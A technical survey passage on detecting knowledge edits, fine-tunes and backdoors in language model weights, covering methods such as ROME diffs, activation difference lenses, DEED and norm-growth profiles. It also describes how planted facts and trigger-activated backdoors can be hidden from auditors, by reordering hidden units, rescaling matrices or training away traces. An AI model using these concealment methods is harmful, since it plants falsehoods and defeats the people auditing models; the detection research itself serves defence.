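The test models contained no knowledge edits. For a ROME edit, Weight Watch would monitor a single direction, the residual vector d, and should flag a text about the Space Needle. This would work only if the transcripts included such a text, whereas KSTER needs only the name "Space Needle".

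### Training a model to describe its own change

Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method from Goel and colleagues, produces a written description instead of directions. They first make thousands of fine-tunes of one base model and label each with what it learned. They then train a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these fine-tunes, makes the model answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" They hope the adapter will also work on fine-tunes that were not used to train it.

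In their first test, each fine-tune made the model bring up a particular topic only when a message began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested it on the other 100. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. With the adapter, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B models averaged 4.76 and the Gemma3-4B models 4.82. When asked without the adapter, they averaged 1.21 and 1.12. The adapter also worked on fine-tunes of higher LoRA rank and on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B, but less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

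The second test comes closer to recovering an implanted fact. Each fine-tune learned from 100 invented news stories about one event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, without seeing the headline that summed them up. A new adapter was trained on 8,760 such fine-tunes, then tested on producing the headline for 100 others. Its headlines averaged 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B, while asking for the headline directly scored 1.00.

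Each of these adapters has learned one kind of change. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news fine-tunes, little better than asking directly. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic, and these got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. Describing a behaviour may be easier because the adapter only has to trigger it, whereas naming the code requires working backwards from the circuit that detects it.

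To use this method on ROME edits, an examiner would probably have to train an adapter on ROME edits. Making 5,000 practice edits to GPT-2 XL would take less than three hours at two seconds each. The secret-code result suggests that the adapter might report "Paris" more reliably than "Space Needle", since the new answer is the edited model's output and the subject is the trigger for it.

### The activation difference lens

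Another way to read a fine-tune is to run both models on the same text and compare their internal states, or activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a model fine-tuned on one narrow subject differs from the original even on text that has nothing to do with it. Their activation difference lens works as follows:

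1. It runs 10,000 random web texts through both models and averages the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer.
2. It turns each average difference into a list of tokens. One way is the logit lens, and another is Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt about repeating words and records what the model predicts next.
3. It adds the difference, scaled up, to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. The resulting text resembles the fine-tuning data.

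They tested 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. A GPT-5 agent received the activation results, could send five prompts to both models, and had to describe the fine-tuning. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results did so for 39%.

Identifying the broad subject gives an auditor much less information than identifying the specific fact. For the models with false facts, a grade of 2 out of 5 required only the topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades required specific claims, such as the false advice to bake at 450 degrees. The agent with the lens scored 4 or more on 30% of all 33 models. An auditor would often learn that somebody had trained the model on baking advice without learning which advice was false.

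The trace largely comes from overfitting, and Minder and colleagues mostly removed it by mixing ordinary text into the training data. When they used as much ordinary text as false-fact documents, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, a tenth as much ordinary text reduced the trace to the original model's level, although the model also learned the false facts less well.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models. The method runs 1,000 texts through both, finds the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears in these lists. It beat the activation difference lens at every mixture of fine-tuning data and ordinary text tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments,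 grouping tokens that tended to rise together produced one group about baking, another about code, and a third made up of capitalised fragments from the headings of the synthetic documents.

Both methods need the change to show up on unrelated text, which knowledge editing is designed to avoid. A single ROME edit should barely alter the average activations on random web pages. Cheng and colleagues found that editing causes smaller and less coherent shifts in a model's activations than fine-tuning does. These methods should therefore work better for fine-tuned falsehoods than for edited ones.

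### Weights against activations

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared the approaches on the same models. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to have one of five hidden behaviours, such as bringing up whales after a secret trigger. They also trained one of the behaviours with a second method, which made six models, and trained a variant of each to hide its trace on ordinary text, for 12 settings in total. They chose words that name each behaviour and recorded the best rank each method gave any of them among 72,558 tokens.

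The weight-based reading took the leading column directions of ΔW, as Weight Watch does, and decoded them into tokens with the logit lens. The J-lens was also tried. It multiplies the direction by a matrix J, estimated from ordinary text, that approximates how a small change at one layer alters the final state.

In the earlier example of a misread edit, the logit lens gave "Rome" because a later layer swapped the two coordinates of d. With J representing that swap, the reading is "Paris":

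$$Jd=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4\\-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-2\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a real model, the path from the subject to the answer depends on the prompt, so an average over ordinary text may not capture it.

A refined version, the J++-lens, filters out noisy estimates of J. With it, the weight-based reading ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and did better than the logit lens in all 12. These are the ranks of the best whale word for four versions of the same model, where 1 is the top of the list:

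| Method | Ordinary version | Trained to hide its trace on ordinary text | Hidden units reordered | Only input-reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The activation and output methods failed to detect the whales when training suppressed the trace on ordinary text, and the weight methods missed them in the last two versions. Reordering an MLP's hidden units, with matching changes to the matrices on either side, doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it makes ΔW large in every direction. The weight methods also covered only matrices that write to the internal state, so they couldn't detect a change confined to the matrices that read from it. An examiner should therefore use both kinds of method.

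Someone could reorder the hidden units to hide a ROME edit as well. The examiner could probably undo the reordering, because ROME doesn't change the first MLP matrix, so that matrix's rows would match the original's in a different order.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one model, which refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger, the weight-based reading of the LoRA version ranked refusal words highly. But it ranked them just as highly for the control, so it showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals but not that a trigger could switch them off.

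The same happened when they searched the input-reading matrices for the trigger itself. The trigger ranked first or second for four of six models, but it also ranked high for their controls. Unlike the row direction of a ROME edit, a direction read from a fine-tune may identify only something that appeared often in the training data.

The hidden behaviour made up 20 to 50% of the training data in every model tested. A single false fact in a large, otherwise ordinary fine-tune would make up a far smaller share, and its direction could rank below the few that these methods examine.

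## Testing a model for a single edit without the original

Without the original model, an examiner has to look for anomalies in the edited matrix itself. The matrix's norm hardly helps with a single edit. If a typical weight in GPT-J's matrix is about 0.02, the matrix's Frobenius norm is about 164, and an edit of norm 7 would raise that by only 0.1%, so the norm is better suited to detecting long runs of edits. Youssef and colleagues tested models with one ROME edit each, measuring how similar the matrix's rows are and how much the model's output changes when the largest SVD components are removed.

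### How similar the rows are

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits*, an earlier version of the same paper, averaged the cosine similarity over every pair of rows. For a matrix with rows w₁ to wₙ, the score is

$$\mathrm{pcs}(W)=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}.$$

"Rows" here are the columns of W in the earlier formulas, because Youssef and colleagues write the key to the left of the matrix. Each row holds what one hidden unit of the MLP adds to the output, and their matrix for GPT-2 XL has 6,400 rows and 1,600 columns. Hugging Face's Transformers library stores GPT-2's matrix in this orientation but GPT-J's and Llama 3's in the other, so an examiner has to transpose those two first.

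ROME adds a multiple of the residual vector d to row i. The multiple is the ith entry of C⁻¹k divided by a number that is the same for all rows, so a row moves in the direction of d if its entry is positive and in the opposite direction if its entry is negative. When most entries have the same sign, most rows move the same way and become more alike. When the signs are evenly split, rows within each half become more alike and rows in different halves become less alike, and the two effects cancel.

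The score depends heavily on how the rows split between d and −d. If an edit is so large that every row points almost exactly along one or the other, with a share p of the rows on one side, the score for a large matrix is about (2p − 1)². That is 0.36 when 80% of the rows are on one side and zero when the rows split evenly, however large the edit is.

In the two GPT models, more than 80% of the update's rows pointed the same way. In Llama 3, about half pointed each way. The scores differ accordingly:

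| Model | Unedited matrix | Edited matrix, averages for 31 relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.000091 | 0.0055 to 0.0179 |
| GPT-J | 0.000194 | 0.0016 to 0.0053 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 0 | −0.0000005 to −0.0000003 |

In GPT-2 XL, the score rose by more than 175 times its original value for edits about twin cities, and in GPT-J it rose by more than 25 times for edits about what a place is named after. It rose least for edits about the original language of a film or programme, by about 60 times in GPT-2 XL and 7.5 times in GPT-J. In Llama 3, it did not rise meaningfully for any relation.

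The 25-fold figure probably overstates the effect of a typical GPT-J edit. The standard deviation for that relation is almost five times the mean. Youssef and colleagues made 100 edits for each relation, and a single edit with a score of about 0.26 would account for both the mean and the standard deviation. The other 99 would then show about a 13-fold rise. The bug in ROME's code occasionally produces an edit that wrecks the model, and such an edit could score that high because its update is large enough to swamp the original matrix.

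Llama 3's even split probably comes from the design of its MLP. In the GPT models, each entry of the key comes from a function that turns negative inputs into values just below zero. Most of these inputs are negative, so most entries share a sign. Llama 3 also multiplies each entry by the output of an additional matrix, which can make the entry positive or negative. Flipping the sign of one unit in that matrix, and of the matching row in W, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of a row is arbitrary, as is a score that depends on it. Qwen2.5 and Mistral models use the same design, so the test probably works only on older architectures.

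An examiner could average the squares of the cosines instead, since squaring removes the sign. But Llama 3's edits are also weaker relative to the matrix, and nobody seems to have tested whether averaging the squares detects them.

### Removing the largest pieces

The other measurement uses the fact that ROME edits tend to appear among the largest SVD pieces of the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues removed the largest piece, then the largest two, and so on up to 15, which gave 16 versions of the model including the intact one. They had each version continue 100 random Wikipedia excerpts by five tokens. They then counted the different continuations of each excerpt, so an excerpt that every version continued the same way counts as 1.

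GPT-J averaged 1.37 different continuations with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited ones. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. The test shows a difference in Llama 3, where row similarity shows none, but the gap is less than half as large as GPT-J's. The unedited averages are above 1 because an unedited matrix also has large pieces that affect the output.

The size of the effect in GPT-J is a little surprising, because an edit about the Space Needle shouldn't much change how the model handles a random Wikipedia excerpt. This may be partly because ROME edits often disturb a model's predictions on unrelated text. Holmov and colleagues found that single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5, but raised that of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 only from 9.46 to 9.59. If the count of continuations largely reflects such side effects,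 an edit with fewer of them will be harder to detect.

The test should also miss most AlphaEdit edits, which don't stand out in the largest pieces. It could miss MEMIT edits too if the examiner tests one layer at a time, because each layer holds only part of the change. Youssef and colleagues ran the test only on ROME edits.

### Setting a threshold

Both measurements differ on average between edited and unedited matrices, at least in some models. To use either as a detector, an examiner needs a threshold and an estimate of how often a clean model would exceed it, and Youssef and colleagues provide neither. The averages also don't show how many edited matrices score as low as clean ones.

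Without a clean copy, the examiner can compare the model's layers with each other. A ROME edit changes only one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, so the examiner can score all 48 and look for an outlier. Testing every layer of Llama 3 for changed continuations would require generating only about a quarter of a million tokens. But some layer will have the highest score even in an unedited model, so the examiner needs to know how far that score can exceed the others without an edit. Unedited layers may differ simply because early and late layers have different functions.

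Youssef and colleagues plotted the row similarity of the unedited matrices in every layer, and the edited GPT matrices were easy to tell apart from them. This is encouraging for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but the comparison used only one clean copy of each model. It doesn't show how much the layers of other clean models vary, or how ordinary fine-tuning changes the score.

The threshold can't be derived from theory either, because one based on random matrices would flag the unedited model. If the 6,400 rows of GPT-2 XL's matrix pointed in random directions, the score would nearly always fall within 0.00001 of zero. The unedited matrix scores nine times that, because training gives the rows a slight common direction.

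The remaining option is to calibrate the detector on models known to be clean. If it raises no false alarms on 300 of them, the examiner can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1%. This assumes the models are independent, which fine-tunes of one base model are not, because they share nearly the same matrices. Even a 1% rate is high for screening a model-sharing site. If one upload in 1,000 contains an edit, and the detector catches every edit, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false.

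*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* uses a collection of 4,000 language models, all trained on the same Shakespeare text. Half were then fine-tuned on Wikipedia with LoRA. A detector trained on labelled examples from this collection correctly classified 86% of test models as fine-tuned or not, using only their weights. A related detector identified the altered weights within fine-tuned models with 95% accuracy. However, these models have only 3 to 5 million parameters, and training thousands of separate eight-billion-parameter models to calibrate a test for edits would be impractical.

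False alarms were a serious problem for a backdoor scanner that can run without a reference model. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the scanner on 22 models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Acting only on the "backdoored" label would have avoided false alarms in this test, but 17 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 16%. The clean models were also in the set used to develop the scanner, which usually makes results look better than they would on new models.

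Another option is to have a capable language model read the weights as text. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra did this without running any code. It flagged a small language model poisoned during training in all 10 runs, but flagged one poisoned by later fine-tuning in only 7. For the fine-tuned model, it mostly pointed to the output weights for the end-of-text token and concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early. A single edited matrix in GPT-J has 67 million entries, too many to read this way.

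### Checking a list of suspect facts

An examiner who suspects that particular facts were edited can check how the model responds to prompts about them. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced this task as DEED, for detecting knowledge edits. Its detector takes a prompt about one fact and records the model's hidden state at the last token and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. A classifier built from many small decision trees then labels the fact edited or unedited. The classifier needs only 126 labelled facts for training, half of them edited.

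The detector works largely because edited models tend to be unusually confident about their new answers. The paper reports precision and recall on test sets with equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, and these imply the following rates for GPT-J:

| Editor and dataset | Edited facts caught | Unedited facts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, zsRE | 97% | 1% |
| ROME, CounterFact | 90% | 9% |
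| MEMIT, zsRE | 90% | 13% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 77% | 20% |
| MEND, zsRE | 85% | 23% |
| MEND, CounterFact | 59% | 39% |

These error rates are too high for searching all the facts stored in a model. If an auditor checked 10,000 facts and one was a ROME edit, the detector would probably find it but would also flag about 140 unedited facts at the zsRE rate, or about 870 at the CounterFact rate.

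A harder test paired each edited fact with an unedited one that had the same answer, such as a false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin and a true one that Marlene Dietrich was born there. For MEMIT edits on zsRE, the detector still identified 91% of the edited facts, but judging by its scores, it also wrongly flagged about 64% of the unedited ones. It had apparently learned to recognise some of the new answers, which doesn't help much when an edit's new answer also occurs in many true facts.

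The detector works better on a fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on. The researchers trained it on edits to GPT-J and applied it to edits in an instruction-tuned version. It caught 94 to 96% of the ROME edits and wrongly flagged roughly 9 to 14% of the unedited facts. An examiner can therefore train the detector on edits made to a public base model and use it to check a fine-tuned version whose edits are unknown.

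The experiments covered only GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, so it is less clear that the approach would work on newer models. Holmov and colleagues compared the original model's average probability for the old answer with the edited model's average probability for the new one. With ROME, the average rose from 0.045 to 0.87 in GPT-2 XL, a gap of 3.8 standard deviations. In Llama 3.2 the gap was only 0.34 standard deviations, so confidence would be a much weaker clue there.

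DEED also assumes that the examiner knows which editor was used, and it doesn't determine whether a model contains any edits. The weight-based tests address that question without a list of facts, but a positive result doesn't identify which fact was edited. Someone with a list could also ask the model each question and check the answers against an encyclopedia. Unlike this check, DEED can help separate a planted falsehood from an error learned in pretraining.

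### Identifying the base model

Before relying on any of these tests, an examiner should check whether the original is available. Most people who edit a model start from a public one, and a ROME edit leaves almost all of the model's weights unchanged.

The shapes of the matrices help identify the base model. GPT-J's edited matrix is 16,384 by 4,096, and Qwen2.5 7B's is 18,944 by 3,584. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both have matrices of 14,336 by 4,096, but they differ in vocabulary size, at 128,256 and 32,000 tokens respectively. The examiner can download the likely base model and compare hashes of the individual matrices. If every matrix matches except one in a middle layer, this confirms the base model and locates the change. The examiner can then subtract one version of that matrix from the other and run KSTER.

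If someone also fine-tuned the model, few of its matrices may exactly match the true base model's, but they should still be far closer to those than to an independently trained model's.

A trusted original also makes small changes easier to find. Tanveer inserted a backdoor into Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, by changing about 0.0002% of its weights. Comparing the edited model with the original revealed a large outlier, while a separate check of the matrices' spectra flagged only one of the two changed matrices.

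The original model is sometimes never made public. A developer who removes Alice's phone number before the first release publishes only the edited weights, so there may be no earlier version to download. A company may also edit a private fine-tune before sharing it. A tester can then still compare the shared model with the public base model, but the edit is mixed with everything the fine-tuning changed.

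## How many edits enlarge a matrix and damage the model

One edit changes a matrix's norm by a fraction of a percent. But a model may receive many edits, for example from a developer who corrects facts every week or an attacker who plants a false history. After enough edits, the changed matrices can grow so large that an examiner notices them without the original model. This growth usually comes with damage to the model's general abilities, so researchers have developed editors that limit both. Those editors also leave less evidence for an examiner to find.

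### How much the norm grows

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in successive batches of 100. They report the results in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, an earlier version of *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*. Both MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed the second MLP matrix in layers 4 to 8. MEMIT raised the norms of these matrices to more than ten times their original values, and AlphaEdit raised them to about twice. The norm of the same matrix in the other layers didn't change. The researchers don't specify which norm they plotted, but they use the Frobenius norm elsewhere in the paper.

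The effect also occurs with other editors. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 successive edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and PMET, another locate-then-edit method. The Frobenius norm of the edited matrices rose with all four.

The growth can be far more than tenfold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, tracked the layer 3 matrix of GPT-J over 10,000 CounterFact edits. They used MEMIT alone and then MEMIT with REVIVE, their method for preventing damage:

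| Edits | MEMIT, L2 norm | MEMIT, L1 norm | With REVIVE, L2 norm | With REVIVE, L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.51 | 688,000 | 105.51 | 688,000 |
| 2,000 | 5,590.36 | 1,370,000 | 153.57 | 747,000 |
| 4,000 | 8,649.95 | 1,750,000 | 156.45 | 771,000 |
| 6,000 | 13,012.32 | 2,290,000 | 159.32 | 796,000 |
| 8,000 | 13,871.72 | 2,510,000 | 161.41 | 813,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,946.66 | 3,920,000 | 163.47 | 830,000 |

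The L1 norm appears to be the sum of the entries' absolute values, and the L2 norm appears to be the Frobenius norm. If the weights of a matrix this size follow a bell curve, an L1 norm of 688,000 implies a Frobenius norm of about 105, which matches the table. A typical weight would then be 0.013, somewhat below the 0.02 assumed in the earlier estimates.

With MEMIT alone, the L2 norm grew almost 200-fold and the L1 norm less than sixfold. The L2 norm squares each entry, so a few very large entries can dominate it. Most of the growth must therefore be in a small share of the weights. An examiner could look for these outliers in a histogram.

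### Why successive updates add up

Adding one matrix to another doesn't have to make it larger. The squared Frobenius norm after an update is

$$\lVert W+\Delta W\rVert_F^2=\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2+2\langle W,\Delta W\rangle,$$

where the last term multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and sums the results. It is negative when the update partly cancels the existing weights. But a matrix with 67 million entries has so many possible directions that an update for one fact will probably be almost at right angles to it. The last term is then small, and the squared norm grows by roughly the square of each update's norm.

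The growth in a matrix's norm gives a rough idea of how many edits it takes before an examiner could notice them. The GPT-J matrix starts with a norm of 105.5. If each ROME edit has a norm of about 7 and is at right angles to the others, about 50 edits would raise the matrix's norm by 10%, and about 680 would double it. After 10,000 edits it would be about 710, nearly seven times the original. MEMIT reached 20,947 even though it spread each edit over several layers, so its updates must have grown larger over time or reinforced each other.

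Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, found a feedback loop that makes the updates larger. They start with an exact formula for ROME's update in the simple case where C is the identity matrix:

$$\lVert W_n\rVert_F^2=\lVert W_{n-1}\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lVert v_*\rVert^2-\lVert W_{n-1}k\rVert^2}{\lVert k\rVert^2}.$$

Here W_{n−1}k is the layer's output for the subject before the nth edit, and v\* is the output that the edit is meant to produce. The matrix grows if the new output vector is longer than the old one and shrinks if it is shorter. For any other C, the same formula holds after rescaling W and k by the square root of C.

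The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (4, −2) has a norm of 5. It maps the key (2, 1), whose squared length is 5, to (3, 6), whose squared length is 45. If an edit changes this output to (7, 4), whose squared length is 65, the matrix's squared norm becomes 25 + (65 − 45)/5 = 29, and its norm rises to 5.4. If the edit changes the output to (3, 0) instead, the norm falls to 4.2.

In long runs on real models, the new outputs that the edits required were longer on average than the old ones, and the gap widened. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that the squared lengths of both rose roughly linearly with the matrix's squared norm, but the new outputs' rose faster. A larger matrix therefore leads to a larger gap, which enlarges the matrix further. This implies exponential growth, and the norms they measured during MEMIT runs on Llama 3 and GPT-J fitted an exponential curve well. But the growth doesn't stay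 exponential indefinitely. In the GPT-J run by Zhang and colleagues, the norm grew 53-fold over the first 2,000 edits but less than fourfold over the next 8,000.

How fast the norm can grow also depends on whether the editor takes earlier edits into account. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derived upper limits for several approaches:

- Repeated ROME or MEMIT edits ignore the earlier ones. Each update can be as large as the first, so the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits.
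- AlphaEdit includes the earlier edits' keys in the matrix it inverts. That matrix grows with every edit, so the largest possible update after s edits is proportional to 1/s. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only logarithmically.
- Their own editor also subtracts whatever earlier updates already do to the new key. The result equals a single batch edit of all the facts so far, and its total change stays below a fixed limit.

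These limits assume that the residual vectors never exceed a certain length, but the feedback loop can push them past it. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the residuals can grow with the weights. When they modified MEMIT to include earlier keys, its norm rose sharply after about 6,000 edits, at the same time as the model's language ability fell.

### What happens to the activations

A layer with a larger matrix tends to add longer vectors to the model's internal state. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through Llama 3 before and after 10,000 edits and calculated how much each attention and MLP part contributed to the total length of these vectors. Layer 8's share rose from 1% to 7% with AlphaEdit and to almost 40% with MEMIT. After the MEMIT edits, the five edited layers together accounted for 85% of the total.

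They call this "importance hacking". The edited layers override information from the rest of the model, which helps the model give the new answers but also suppresses information it needs for other tasks.

Gupta, Fang and colleagues measured the length of the internal state after repeated ROME edits to layer 17 of GPT-2 XL. It matched the original model's up to layer 17 and then fell below it. After 2,000 edits, it was about half the original length at layer 40. Although the edited layer's own output grows, the later layers' outputs shrink.

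The states also pointed in different directions. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell apart the original model's internal states at any two layers, and the classifiers were nearly 100% accurate. On the edited model, accuracy fell for the layers just after the edit, and after 2,000 edits the classifiers often assigned a state to the wrong layer.

Those classifiers require the original model, but an examiner can calculate each layer's share of the output from the edited model alone. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues report that the edited layers had much larger shares than their neighbours.

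### Seeing the growth without the original

Neighbouring layers of a trained model tend to have similar norms. Liu, Liu and colleagues report norms of 170, 177, 181, 182 and 191 for layers 4 to 8 of Qwen3-8B after 1,000 edits with their editor, which enlarges matrices relatively little. Neighbouring layers here differ by at most about 5%, so even AlphaEdit's doubling should be easy to see, and MEMIT's tenfold increase would be obvious.

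An uneven rise in norms also helps rule out most ordinary training. Gupta, Fang and colleagues examined Llama 2 7B after further pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python, after full fine-tuning on 110,000 programming questions, and after LoRA fine-tuning on the same questions. In all three cases, norms rose together in every attention and MLP matrix. The researchers don't consider this growth harmful, because the layers stay in balance.

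Fine-tuning only a few layers leaves the same kind of profile as editing. Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that the norm also rose steadily when they made successive knowledge updates with localized fine-tuning. A bump in the profile therefore shows where someone changed the model, but not whether they edited or fine-tuned it. The bump's position is only weak evidence of editing, since anyone fine-tuning a model could choose the layers that editing methods usually change.

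Someone could also hide the bump by rescaling the weights. In a Llama-style MLP, one of the two matrices that produce the key can be multiplied by ten and the edited matrix divided by ten without changing the model's output. The examiner should therefore compare all three MLP matrices with those of neighbouring layers, because the edited matrix may look normal while one of the others is ten times too large.

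The papers compare edited models with their own originals, so they don't establish how often an unedited model has an unusually large layer. We would need to know that rate to judge whether a 20% increase is a sign of editing, though we would hardly need it for a tenfold increase.

### Sudden failure and gradual decline

A matrix can have a large norm after only one edit. The key-mismatch bug in ROME's original code could give a single edit to GPT-J a norm of about 3,500. If the matrix started with a norm near 105, this update would make its norm more than 30 times larger.

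An SVD of the enlarged matrix could help distinguish one defective edit from thousands of edits to different subjects. The defective edit adds one very large singular value, whereas the thousands of edits should enlarge many. An examiner who has the original model can subtract the original matrix from the edited one and check whether the difference has rank one.

The bug is now mainly of historical interest. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli made 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J with r-ROME, their corrected version of ROME. The updates were orders of magnitude smaller than those in a typical failed run with the old code, and they grew smoothly. The model kept its general abilities.

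Yang and colleagues found that the same correction kept the model intact, but for the subjects that used to cause collapse, the edited model often failed to give the new answer when the prompt began with the subject's name. The editor had written the answer for a key computed with other text before the name. When the researchers put one of the editor's random prefixes before the prompt, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J gave the new answer every time, though they did so for only 17% and 33% of paraphrased prompts. An auditor should therefore test such subjects both with and without neutral text before the name.

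Fixing the bug doesn't prevent the slower decline caused by many ordinary edits. Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. The edits and the model's scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, held up in the early rounds but deteriorated quickly after round 10. By round 20, almost nothing remained of either.

The number of edits that makes a model collapse depends on the editing method, the model and the order of the edits. Liu, Zhu and colleagues edited one fact at a time and defined collapse as the point where a combined editing score fell to 60 out of 100. With MEMIT, Llama 3 collapsed after 400 edits and GPT-J after 1,600. With AlphaEdit, they collapsed after 4,000 and 17,000. After 1,500 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, the score was 82 when the edits followed the dataset's normal order and 55 when the edits that required the largest changes came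 first.

### Four explanations for the decline

Norm growth is the explanation favoured by Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues. To test it, they added a penalty to MEMIT for moving the matrix away from its original weights, which changes the update to

$$\Delta W=D\,K^{\top}\left(C+KK^{\top}+\lambda_n I\right)^{-1}.$$

A larger λₙ gives a smaller update. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, the penalty raised the overall editing score from 50.1 to 71.9, and the model kept its general abilities for longer. A score near 50 is effectively a complete failure, because each part of the score depends only on which of two answers the model assigns the higher probability.

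However, growth doesn't seem to be the whole problem. The penalty helped much less with AlphaEdit and with EMMET, the batch version of ROME. With MEMIT on Llama 3, it also didn't make the generated text less repetitive. Fine-tuning the whole model raises its norms without such damage, so an imbalance between layers is a more plausible cause than size alone.

PRUNE, a method from 2024, focuses on the condition number, which is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. A high condition number means a small relative change in the input can cause a large relative change in the output. The matrix W′ in the first worked example has singular values of 10 and 5, so its condition number is 2. If the edit were ten times larger, the singular values would be 100 and 5, and the condition number would be 20.

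*DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) explains that PRUNE's creators reached this diagnosis by theoretical analysis and designed the method to slow the growth of the condition number. Liu, Liu and colleagues object that the analysis considers individual edits and doesn't follow the matrix through a long sequence of them. PRUNE also did poorly in tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, where Llama 3 and GPT-J collapsed at the same points as with plain MEMIT. Those tests used an implementation of PRUNE from AlphaEdit's code, and the method could fail even if the diagnosis is right. Still, this explanation has the least experimental support of the four.

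Cao and colleagues blame the side effects that each update has on other subjects' keys, which they call superimposed noise. For the edit with key k_e, they define the noise as

$$\text{noise}_e=\Big\lVert\sum_i\Delta W_i\,k_e\Big\rVert^2-\lVert\Delta W_e\,k_e\rVert^2,$$

the squared length of the change from all edits together, minus that of the intended change. They measured the average noise during AlphaEdit runs on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 and a MEMIT run on GPT-2 XL. The success of the edits declined as the noise increased, then dropped sharply once the noise passed a certain level.

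The noise depends on how strongly other updates respond to the subject's key and on how much the residual vectors overlap. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's updates responded far less to other edits' keys than MEMIT's did, which may explain why AlphaEdit's edits last longer. The researchers' method, DeltaEdit, reduces the overlap by searching for a residual vector at right angles to the earlier ones when earlier edits already disturb a new subject's output too much.

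Under this definition, harmful interference can lower the average noise. Suppose an edit should change a subject's output by (4, −2), which has a squared length of 20. If later edits add (2, −1), the total is (6, −3), and the noise is 45 − 20 = 25. If they instead add (−2, 1), they cancel half of the edit, but the noise is 5 − 20 = −15. Larger updates also tend to produce more noise, so the correlation doesn't separate this explanation from norm growth.

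Zhang and colleagues propose that edits damage the matrix's dominant singular directions, meaning those with the largest singular values. They ran three experiments on Llama 3:

1. They rebuilt the MLP matrices from only the largest pieces, keeping just enough to account for 5% of the sum of all singular values. The model still achieved about 63% of its original performance on GLUE tasks.
2. They divided the singular directions into ten groups by size and added random changes of equal Frobenius norm to one group at a time. Changes to the largest directions sharply reduced performance, while changes to the smallest had little effect.
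3. They followed the dominant directions through the 20 rounds of MEMIT edits. By round 20, they were nearly at right angles to the original ones.

The second experiment is the most informative because changes of the same size did very different amounts of damage, which norm growth alone can't explain. The third is harder to interpret. Performance had been falling quickly since round 10, but the dominant directions as a group shifted sharply only after about round 15. A large enough edit also becomes a dominant direction itself, so some of the apparent rotation may be edits displacing the original ones.

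The four explanations are closely related, because updates that keep growing enlarge the matrix, usually raise its condition number, interfere with each other and displace its dominant directions. The experiments suggest that both the size and the direction of the updates matter, and remedies that constrain either one can work.

### Remedies and the traces they leave

ENCORE, from Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, combines the norm penalty with early stopping. MEMIT normally keeps adjusting the demanded output after the new answer becomes the most likely one. ENCORE stops as soon as the new answer ranks first for every prompt used in the search.

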